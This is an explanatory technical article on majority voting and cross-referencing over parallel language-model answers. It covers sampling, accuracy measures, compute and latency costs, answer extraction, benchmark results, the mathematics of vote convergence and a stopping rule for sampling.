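# Voting and cross-referencing among parallel language-model answers: how they improve correctness and what slow answers cost

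## Asking a language model the same question several times

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If it is asked the same question ten times, it will usually produce ten different pieces of reasoning, and quite often more than one final answer. Many systems now use this variation, aiming for a more reliable answer than one attempt gives. They collect several answers in parallel, then either choose the most common one or give them all to a model that writes a new one. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, describe sampling many outputs and aggregating them as the standard way to use extra computation on a question. The wait is sometimes longer too, because a system that needs all ten answers cannot reply before the slowest one arrives.

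### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position in its output, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit.

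Variation enters when the software picks the token. As Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, software that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) gets the same output from the same input every time. Sampling draws the token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

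P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T).

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.62 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Operators usually also remove unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

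Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a single different draw early on can change the rest of the text. This is why one model can give several answers to the same question. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, but Xiao and Zhu warn that their average quality may drop. Anyone collecting answers therefore needs a temperature high enough to vary them but low enough to keep their quality acceptable.

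### Written reasoning

Most models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Xiao and Zhu illustrate it with the problem of finding the total price of three pairs of shoes at $40 a pair and two shirts at $20 each, with 10% off. The model writes that the shoes cost $120, the shirts cost $40, the sum is $160, the discount is $16, and the answer is $144. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can work through a hard problem as a series of easier ones. A trace is one complete attempt, including both the written reasoning and the final answer.

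Reasoning traces have grown long. Developers train current reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and during this training models have picked up habits such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. According to Xiao and Zhu, a trace for a complex task can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The technology news site The Decoder, citing an OpenAI paper, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's earlier models, used about 33,200 tokens on average at its highest setting. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists a wait of 232 seconds before the first token of the answer in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its profile of Anthropic's strongest public model at maximum effort. The model produces 103 tokens per second, so if it reasons at that speed, it could generate roughly 24,000 tokens during the wait.

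The written steps can be wrong even when the answer is correct. Xiao and Zhu give the example of a model that solves 2x + 4 = 10 by taking half of 10 and subtracting 2, which happens to give the correct answer, 3. The usual accuracy measures are based only on the final answer.

### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a weak model attempts the shopping problem ten times. Four traces end in the right answer, $144. Three end in $160 because they leave out the discount, two in $148 because they apply it only to the shoes, and one in $176 because it adds the discount instead of subtracting it.

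The accuracy of a single trace, pass@1, is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The chance that at least one of k traces is right is pass@k. For n traces of which c are right, Xiao and Zhu give the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten traces and 20 ways to choose three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 0.83.

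Majority@k, which Xiao and Zhu call Cons@k, is the accuracy of a vote over k traces. It depends on how many answers are wrong and how often the wrong answers agree. Of the 120 possible selections of three traces, 40 contain at least two right ones, so the vote is correct. Another 44 contain one right trace and two with different wrong answers, and breaking these three-way ties at random gives the right answer a third of the time. Majority@3 is therefore about 0.46. If all six wrong traces had ended in $160, there would be no ties and majority@3 would be 0.33.

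| | Wrong answers split 3, 2 and 1 | All six wrong answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| pass@3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| majority@3 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Vote over all ten | right | wrong |

In the left-hand column, the correct answer, $144, wins the vote among all ten traces with a vote share of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1 over $160. People call this a majority vote, but it is strictly a plurality because the winner has less than half the votes. In the right-hand column, the wrong answer, $160, wins with a vote share of 0.6 and a larger margin than $144 had.

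A high pass@k helps a user only if there is a way to recognise the right answer among the k. Programming tasks often have one, because software can run each candidate program against tests. For a question with no such check, pass@k is the upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks one of the k answers, and majority@k is the accuracy of picking the most common one. Benchmarks report each measure averaged over all their questions.

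### Parallel attempts and one longer attempt

A model can also use extra computation to extend a single trace, testing and revising its result as it goes. Each new step can build on earlier ones, but the model has to generate the tokens one after another, so the wait grows with the length of the trace. Xiao and Zhu also point out that a whole derivation fails if the model loses track at step 50 of a value it calculated in step 2.

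Parallel attempts each start from the original question, so a mistake in one does not affect the others, and the wait is only as long as the longest trace. The drawback, as Park and colleagues note, is that the attempts cannot use one another's discoveries while they are running. Splitting a job into parts is a different kind of parallel work. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a lead agent that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents on engineering work, but this kind of delegation does not produce competing answers to one question.

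The simplest way to combine several attempts is to vote. In self-consistency, the system samples traces independently from one model, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. The vote ignores the reasoning, but software must be able to recognise when two answers are the same, such as "0.5" and "1/2". Voting therefore suits numerical and multiple-choice questions but not essays, because two good essays on the same subject won't match.

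The alternative is to have a model read the answers. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov et al., 2025) calls this cross-referencing. In the best-known arrangement, mixture-of-agents (MoA), several proposer models each write a candidate answer, and an aggregator model reads all the candidates and writes a combined one. MoA can have several layers, each reading everything the previous layer wrote. Cross-referencing works on free text, and the aggregator can combine a correct step from one candidate with a correct conclusion from another. It also adds another round of generation, which cannot start until the candidates are ready.

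Laboratories also use parallel attempts in their products. Google offers paying subscribers a mode called Deep Think. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes it as using "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously". A later version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. The two systems are different model versions, so the gap does not isolate the effect of parallel attempts.

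In a cleaner comparison from September 2026, Park and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. They ran k agents independently and counted the best result, then ran k agents that could exchange notes through a shared directory. A team that shared notes matched the success rate of about four times as many independent agents. The researchers add that independent attempts may still do better when computation is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress.

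### Generating many traces at once

The accelerators that run language models, usually graphics processors (GPUs), are well suited to parallel attempts. To produce one token of one trace, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. In a batch, the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token of many traces at the same time.

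He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?*, calculated how far this slack extends. They estimated that dense feed-forward layers, which account for much of the arithmetic in many models, require about 2bN/s operations per byte fetched, where b is the number of sequences in the batch, N is the number of token positions the chip processes at once in each sequence, and s is the number of bytes per stored value. Ordinary generation has N = 1, so with two-byte values each extra trace adds one operation per byte. Extra traces add almost no time in these layers until the number of operations per byte reaches the chip's ratio of peak arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth.

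Their experiments mostly varied N, but the formula multiplies b by N, and the range of N that adds almost no time did shrink in proportion as the batches grew. Other parts of a model follow different rules. Across the models and chips they tested, an estimate based only on idle arithmetic capacity could overstate this range by up to 23 times, so it is worth measuring on the machine in question.

Spare computing capacity is greatest when one person runs a model on their own hardware. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Malach (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in parallel on programming problems and used tests to select among the outputs. With this method, the model roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and beat it on three others, using about a quarter of the memory and running up to six times as fast.

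Memory is a separate limit. To produce a new token, the model uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in the trace. The software stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. The cache grows with each token and occupies accelerator memory until the trace ends. Ten traces of one question can share the cached part for the question itself, but each needs its own space for the tokens it generates. If each trace generates 30,000 tokens, that space must hold keys and values for 300,000 tokens in total.

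Traces in a batch also finish at different times. In the simplest scheme, the whole batch runs until its longest trace is done, and finished traces leave their places unused. Continuous batching lets the software replace a finished trace with a waiting request after any step. This keeps the chip busy, but the person who asked the original question still has to wait for its last trace.

### Tokens, money and latency

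Asking a model the same question several times affects the total number of tokens, the price, and the latency, which do not rise and fall together. The total number of tokens roughly measures the work done. The price depends on the type of token and the provider. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, but only $0.20 per million input tokens read from a cache. Latency is the time from the question to the final answer.

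At those prices, the output of ten traces of 30,000 tokens each costs $12. At the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, the traces take about 49 minutes if run one after another, or just under five minutes if run in parallel at the same speed. The cost is $12 either way. Anthropic also sells a fast mode at up to 2.5 times the speed for double the price, which could cut the parallel wait to about two minutes and would raise the bill to $24.

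Estimating the cost from output tokens alone can also be misleading. Across all its tests, Artificial Analysis recorded 275 million output tokens from the model at maximum effort, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. The model also processed 28.3 billion input tokens, about a hundred times its output. The average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

A straggler is a trace that runs much longer than the others and delays the final answer. If one of the ten parallel traces ran to 90,000 tokens, the standard bill would rise by a fifth, to $14.40, and the wait would triple to nearly fifteen minutes.

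## Taking a majority vote over sampled answers

Once the traces are finished, self-consistency extracts an answer from each one, groups equivalent answers, and counts them. This is ordinary text processing, but extracting and grouping are harder than counting, and a careless choice in either can change which answer wins.

### The procedure, with an example

The method comes from researchers at Google, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The operator prompts a model to reason before answering and samples n traces at a temperature above zero. Software then extracts the final answer from each trace, converts equivalent answers to one standard form, counts them and breaks any tie. If aᵢ is the standardised answer from trace i, the vote returns

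answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a).

The term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if trace i ended in a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for a. "Arg max" means the answer with the most votes. Two traces that reach the same answer through different reasoning add to the same total, which Wang and colleagues call marginalising out the reasoning.

Suppose a bag holds two red and two blue marbles, and the question asks for the probability that two marbles drawn together differ in colour. Four of the six possible pairs are mixed, so the right answer is 2/3. Of seven traces, two end in 2/3 and another ends in 4/6, which is the same number. Two end in 1/2 because they calculate as if the first marble were put back before the second draw. One ends in 1/3, the probability that the colours match. The seventh reaches the length limit mid-calculation, and the last number in it happens to be 1/2.

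| How the software treats the traces | 2/3 | 4/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges equal fractions, ignores the unfinished trace | 3 | – | 2 | 1 | 2/3 wins |
| Compares exact text, ignores the unfinished trace | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | tie |
| Merges equal fractions, takes the last number from the unfinished trace | 3 | – | 3 | 1 | tie |
| Compares exact text, takes the last number from the unfinished trace | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 wins |

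Either shortcut alone produces a tie, and the two together produce a wrong answer, although the traces are the same in every row.

### Extracting answers and breaking ties

The simplest way to make extraction reliable is to have the model end its answer in a fixed format. The example solutions in Wang and colleagues' prompts ended with "The answer is" and a value, and for arithmetic their software took the first number after those words. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) instead used software that looked for a boxed answer, then for the phrase "the answer is", then for an equals sign at the end of a line, and finally took the last number in the text. That last rule finds an answer in almost any trace, including one that never reached a conclusion.

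A trace can also state two answers. The software in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, keeps the last one because a model may revise its reasoning before it finishes. It also flags any response that contains conflicting answers, so the operator can check how often the rule matters.

A live system does not have the correct answer, so it has to merge equivalent answers without it. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, did the same in their experiments, standardising the format of answers before comparing any of them with the reference. Answers to multiple-choice questions also need checking. In tests of eight open models, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with only four options. Removing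 replies that matched no option reduced the number to four. Google's Gemma 3 models were especially likely to give such replies. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, 5% to 7% of their replies could not be matched to an option, typically because the model gave a calculated value instead of a letter.

Software can break ties at random or, as Mehta did, by taking the tied answer that comes first in the list. In a parallel system, if the list follows the order in which traces finish, the second rule picks the tied answer that a trace reached first. Ties can occur even with an odd number of traces if more than two answers are possible.

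### Unfinished traces

Ma and Zhang treat truncated and missing answers as abstentions, meaning that the trace adds no vote. Deleting the trace gives the same winner but a different vote share. In the marble example, the answer 2/3 has a share of 0.50 among the six usable answers and 0.43 among all seven traces. The difference matters if the system uses the share, for example to pass a question to a person when no answer reaches half.

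An earlier version of Ma and Zhang's experiment measured agreement among usable responses, provided at least six of the eight were usable. The main version measured agreement among all eight attempts. If six responses are usable and five of them agree, the earlier version gives a share of 0.83 and the main version gives 0.63. The main version is more cautious because missing answers lower the leading answer's share.

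How often traces are cut off depends on the questions. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per trace, Althoubi found that fewer than 1% were cut off on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the four reasoning models ran out of tokens in 8% to 11% of traces. A limit that is generous for easy questions can therefore remove a noticeable share of the votes on hard ones. Ma and Zhang allowed 60,000 tokens for one model and 92,000 for the other two.

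Unusable replies also affect the reported scores. Gemma 3 12B scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond when Althoubi counted unusable replies as wrong, and 38.6% when he left them out. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* counts them as wrong for ordinary accuracy but excludes them from some of its other percentages. Two published scores are comparable only if both are based on the same rule for these replies.

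### Temperature and the number of traces

Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the others. Voting remained effective when they varied the temperature and the top-k and top-p cut-offs on their largest model. Althoubi and Ma and Zhang both used a temperature of 0.6, and other recent experiments went up to 0.9. Any temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 is a reasonable place to start.

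Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 traces. The number a question needs depends on how far the leading answer is ahead of the others. In Ma and Zhang's results on 150 contest problems, doubling the number did not reliably help. Voting over 16 traces instead of 8 raised Qwen3-30B from 84.0% to 84.2% and gpt-oss-20b from 78.0% to 81.3%, but lowered a smaller DeepSeek model from 71.3% to 69.6%. The 8-trace figures come from a single set of traces and the 16-trace figures from an average of three, so small differences between them mean little.

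### The original experiments

Reasoning models did not yet exist in 2022, so Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples in each prompt to show the model how to write out its steps. They tested UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), GPT-3 (175 billion) and PaLM (540 billion). For each question they sampled 40 traces and took a majority vote on the answer. They averaged the accuracy over ten runs and compared it with that of a single greedy trace.

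On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% and the better of two GPT-3 versions from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, but UL2 only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, PaLM gained about six points. On a task that involved joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero both with a single answer and with a vote over 40, and voting cannot return an answer that the model never produces.

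Comparing 40 traces with one is uneven, so the researchers also tested other ways to use extra computation, each on only one model. On GPT-3, they sampled the same number of traces and returned the trace the model had assigned the highest probability, which helped much less than voting. On UL2, they tried beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts side by side. With ten beams, it scored 16.1% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, while a vote over ten samples scored 25.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to beam search producing texts that are too much alike.

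The third comparison varied the prompt instead of sampling. LaMDA answered each GSM8K question greedily under 40 different orderings of the worked examples, and a vote over those answers scored 19.2%. A vote across three separately written sets of examples scored 18.6%. Both are well below the 27.7% from sampling 40 traces with one prompt. Voting also made up for errors in the prompt. Putting random numbers into the reasoning of the worked examples lowered LaMDA's greedy accuracy from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting with the same faulty examples reached 23.4%.

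Accuracy kept rising up to 40 traces, though most of the gain came from the first 5 to 10. Part of that early gain only recovers the accuracy lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with a greedy trace and averaged 19.7% with a single sampled one. A vote over five samples scored 24.9%, about five points better than one sample but only about one point better than greedy decoding. The smaller gain is the relevant one when deciding whether to add voting to a system that now uses greedy decoding.

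### Free text and program code

Exact matching can fail even on an answer as short as a name. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was asked 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. "Stephen King" received 47 votes and the correct answer, "Dean Koontz", received 42. "Steven King" received one, which the software counted as a separate answer. Merging the two spellings of King would have made the count more accurate but widened the wrong answer's lead from five votes to six.

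Longer answers require another way to decide which responses agree. In universal self-consistency, a model reads all the candidates in one prompt and picks the one most consistent with the rest. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this method on three open models, with ten candidates per question, in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. The method increased running time by 7% to 18% and memory use by 8% to 20%, because the model has to process all the candidates again as new input.

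The picking model is also poor at identifying the most common answer. Across seven benchmarks, the response it chose from Llama 3.1 8B's candidates belonged to the largest group 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a random choice. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the figures were 90% and 86%. Oh and Lee note that the model often relies on its own reasoning and sometimes chooses a better answer than the majority's. Universal self-consistency is therefore closer to having a model judge the answers than to taking a vote.

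Oh and Lee's alternative, Latent Self-Consistency, compares the model's internal representations of the responses. The software adds six special tokens to the end of each response and runs the model on those tokens alone, reusing the KV cache from generation. It averages the six resulting lists of numbers into one vector per response. If Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for responses i and j, then among N responses the score of response i is

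wᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(Sᵢⱼ / 0.5),

and the response with the highest score wins. The exponential gives close matches more influence than distant ones, so a few odd responses cannot pull the choice away from the main group. Before using the method, the researchers train the six tokens so that responses with the same answer get similar vectors. The rest of the model stays as it was. An operator needs access to the model's internals for this, which a commercial API does not normally provide.

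This method chose a response from the largest group 93% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B and added less than 1% to the running time. On short answers, it was about as accurate as ordinary voting, with averages within 0.3 points for all three models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 54.5% to 57.9%, but the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 82.3%. With Qwen3-8B, a much simpler method that compares the words in the responses scored 80.3% on the same benchmark, against 79.3% for this method.

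Programs can be compared more reliably because software can run them. It can give every candidate the same inputs, group the programs that produce identical outputs and return one from the largest group. Malach's experiments selected programs using tests with known results. Grouping by output needs only the inputs, so it also works when the correct results are unknown. However, two programs may agree on every input tried and still differ on others.

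Ma and Zhang applied a related idea to mathematics. Besides the 16 ordinary traces, each model wrote eight Python programs to calculate the answer, which the researchers then ran. If at least six of the eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the majority vote, their answer replaced the voted one. For every 100 cases, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes and overturned no correct ones. With a threshold of five, it corrected 2.8 and overturned 0.7. Using eight more ordinary traces instead, under the same six-of-eight rule, raised accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, so the programs provided a benefit that more sampling did not. But the programs often failed to run or gave no usable output. In 29% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, fewer than five programs produced an answer.

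### What voting adds to recent models

The large gains of 2022 came from models that made many mistakes. In January 2026, Mehta tested voting on four of the leading models at the time, using 100 GSM8K problems. In April, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reported a larger test on 1,037 questions from practice papers for the American law school admission exam. Both tests compared one answer with a vote over five.

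| Questions | Model | One trace | Vote over five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Law school exam | GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Law school exam | Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Law school exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Law school exam | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% |

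In Mehta's test, only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, and no model did better with 20 traces than with five. The GSM8K figures look doubtful. GPT-5.2's score of 78% with one trace matches GPT-3's score with voting in 2022. Mehta capped traces at 1,024 tokens and used the last number in the text as a fallback answer, so some errors may come from cut-off traces or faulty extraction. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 graded problems.

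The drop in Claude's score was not statistically significant. Mehta attributes it to overthinking, with the model doubting correct answers when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. That explanation cannot be right if the samples are independent, because the model then generates each one without access to the others.

The law school results are cleaner, but most of these models had little room to improve. GPT-5's first trace got about 28 of the 1,037 questions wrong, and voting corrected 18 of them without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. The gain looks smaller against Ku's separate single-answer run on the same questions, in which GPT-5 scored 98.8%, only 0.2 points below the vote. The small DeepSeek model gave conflicting answers far more often, and voting corrected 98 of its answers but made 58 correct ones wrong.

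The first trace alone is a noisy baseline for measuring the gain from voting, and averaging the scores of all the traces requires no extra sampling. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MATH-500, the first trace scored 94.8% and a vote over eight traces scored 96.4%, an apparent gain of 1.6 points. The eight traces averaged 95.7%, which reduces the gain to 0.7 points.

On easy benchmarks, even a perfect method could add only a few points. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one trace to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which used about 15 times as many tokens as one. In that experiment, a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Althoubi suggests dividing the gain by the share of questions that one trace gets wrong. By that measure, both the reasoning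 and the non-reasoning models in his study recovered about a quarter of their possible gain on MATH-500, though the raw gain was three times larger for the non-reasoning models.

Voting has more room to improve accuracy on harder questions. With eight traces, the four open reasoning models Althoubi tested, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, gained an average of 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA-Diamond. These gains are approximate because the baseline is a single trace. Some of the improvement on AIME may come from unfinished traces, since a trace that runs out of tokens usually counts as a wrong answer by itself but can be left out of a vote over eight.

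Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports less favourable results for voting on GPQA-Diamond, comparing the expected accuracy of one trace with that of a vote over 64 on each question. For the two small models that Althoubi cites from this work, voting lowered expected accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions. Overall accuracy did not necessarily fall. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points, whereas it can raise accuracy by up to 40 points on a question the model gets right six times in ten.

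On Ma and Zhang's 150 contest problems, from November 2026, the majority vote over 16 traces was right 78.4% of the time on average across their three models. The correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases, including 43% of those where the vote was wrong. In the other 57% of wrong votes, no method of choosing among the 16 answers could have found it. Ma and Zhang did not report single-trace accuracy, so the gain from voting is unknown.

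## When the most common answer is the right one

For a given prompt and sampling settings, a model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer. A vote over sampled traces estimates which answer is most probable. In a small vote, a less probable answer can win by chance, but as the number of traces grows, the vote converges on the most probable one. Adding traces therefore improves accuracy on questions where the model's most probable answer is right, but makes an error more likely on the rest.

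### Two possible answers

Take a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability p in each trace. With an odd number of independent traces, n, the vote is right if more than half of the traces are right. The probability of this is

P(vote is right) = Σⱼ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where j runs over every whole number from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If p is 0.6 and n is 5, the chance of exactly three right traces is 0.346, of four 0.259, and of five 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so five votes raise accuracy from 60% to 68.3%. Accuracy reaches 75.3% with 11 votes, 82.6% with 21 and about 98% with 101. If p is 0.4, voting lowers accuracy, from 40% with one trace to 31.7% with five and 17.4% with 21.

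With two possible answers and random tie-breaking, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. A sixth vote on a yes-or-no question therefore uses more compute without improving accuracy.

*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) traces the mathematics of majority voting to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict if its members judge independently and each does better than chance.

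### More than two possible answers

Voting helps whenever a trace is right more than half the time, but when there are more than two possible answers, it can also help when a trace is right less often. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and six wrong answers have 10% each. A trace is wrong 60% of the time, but the wrong votes are split among six answers. With ties broken at random, the right answer wins 59.6% of the time with five traces and 78.9% of the time with 11, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of traces grows.

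For voting to work, the right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one. By the law of large numbers, each answer's vote share approaches its probability as more answers are sampled. In the example, the right answer's probability is at least 0.3 higher than that of any wrong answer, so once every share is within 0.15 of its probability, no wrong answer can have more votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the argument for models that are right more than half the time, but adds that the right answer can still win when a model is right 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are diverse.

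Low accuracy per trace is therefore less of a problem on open-ended questions, where errors can spread across many different answers. On a four-option question, all the errors fall on three wrong options, so one of them is more likely to get more votes than the right answer.

### When more votes lower accuracy

Accuracy does not always improve steadily with the number of traces, although the same guide claims it does. The claim can fail on a test set that mixes questions the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a trace is right 70% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half.

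| Votes per question | Accuracy on the 70% questions | Accuracy on the 40% questions | Accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% | 58.4% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% | 57.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

Two extra votes can change the result only if the leading answer is ahead by a single vote. Such close votes become rare sooner on the 70% questions than on the 40% questions, which are nearer to an even split. Accuracy therefore rises at first, mostly from gains on the 70% questions, then falls, mostly from losses on the 40% questions, until the system does worse than a single trace.

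Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out where the peak lies. Let α be the share of questions on which a trace is right with probability p₁, above one half, and let p₂ be the probability on the rest, below one half. When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of votes is about

n* = 2 log[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

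For the test set in the table, this gives 10.4, and the best odd number is 11. The opposite pattern also occurred in simulations with probabilities of 65% and 10%. Accuracy first fell and then rose, because the vote settles on the wrong answer almost at once when a trace is right only 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real answers from GPT-3.5. On one benchmark, AVERITEC, which has 500 factual claims with four possible verdicts each, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of traces went from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. A single trace therefore has a 34% chance of giving the right verdict, but a vote over 100 traces has at most a 6% chance of choosing it.

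An operator can look for this peak by running votes of several sizes on questions with known answers. The researchers fitted a curve to results for 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 traces and used it to predict accuracy for other numbers of traces. On AVERITEC, the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The best number applies only to the mix of questions tested, so it can change if users start asking harder ones.

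### How many votes a question needs

The speed of convergence depends mainly on the true margin, d, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most probable answers. To see why, give each trace a score of +1 if it ends in the most probable answer, −1 if it ends in the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The expected score per trace is d. The runner-up can tie or win only if the scores add up to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than

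exp(−n d² / 2).

With two candidates and a margin of 0.3, 67 votes are enough to keep the error at or below 5%. With a margin of 0.1, the bound requires 600, since a margin one-third as large needs nine times as many votes. Both figures are higher than necessary. By direct calculation, about 30 votes are enough at a margin of 0.3 and about 270 at 0.1.

With k possible answers, any of the k − 1 rivals could win by luck, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan multiply the bound by k − 1. The earlier example, with one answer at 40% and six at 10%, also has a margin of 0.3, and this version requires 107 votes. They also give a tighter bound, which replaces exp(−d²/2) with 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are now the probabilities of the two leading answers. It requires 46 votes because it accounts for the traces that support neither leading answer, which add no noise to the contest between them. A lead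 of 40% to 10% is therefore more secure than one of 65% to 35%, although the margins are equal.

### A rule for when to stop sampling

The operator of a live system does not know the true margin. Checking after every vote and stopping once the lead looks convincing raises the risk of error, because each check is another opportunity to mistake a random lead for a real one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, whose error limit holds however often the software checks the votes.

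The rule works like a series of bets. Before each new vote, the software notes the current leader and runner-up and chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1, using only earlier votes. It keeps two scores, both starting at 1. For the first score, a vote for the leader multiplies it by 2θ, a vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 2(1 − θ), and any other vote leaves it unchanged. The second score is updated the same way, but it compares the leader with all the answers other than the runner-up, grouped together.

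If the leader is no more probable than its opponent, each bet is at best fair, so the score cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/ε is then at most ε, where ε is the error the operator will accept. Sampling stops when both scores have reached 1/ε.

Suppose the operator accepts an error of 5%, so both scores must reach 20, and fixes θ at 0.75. Each vote for the leader multiplies both scores by 1.5. The first vote only establishes a leader, and eight more in a row bring the scores to 25.6, so sampling stops after nine unanimous votes. A vote for the runner-up halves the first score, and the leader needs almost two more votes to make up the loss.

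The second test can be stricter than necessary. In the example with one answer at 40% and six at 10%, the five answers other than the leader and the runner-up total 50%. The leader does not beat them as a group, so sampling would usually continue to its limit even though the vote is very likely to have found the most probable answer. A more general version of the test compares the leader with several runners-up separately. With three runners-up, the remaining answers total only 30%, so sampling can stop.

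They tested the basic version on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 traces per problem. At an accepted error of 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 74.9 traces and scored 62.2%, the same as with all 100. Accepting an error of 40% reduced the average only to 73.1. A plain vote over ten traces scored 61.6%, so an operator who cares only about accuracy would save far more traces by lowering the limit than by using the certificate.

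The certificate guarantees only that the winning answer is probably the one the model is most likely to give. The final vote was wrong on more than a third of these problems. The rule saves tokens only if the system has not yet started the remaining traces. Stopping traces that are already running requires other methods.

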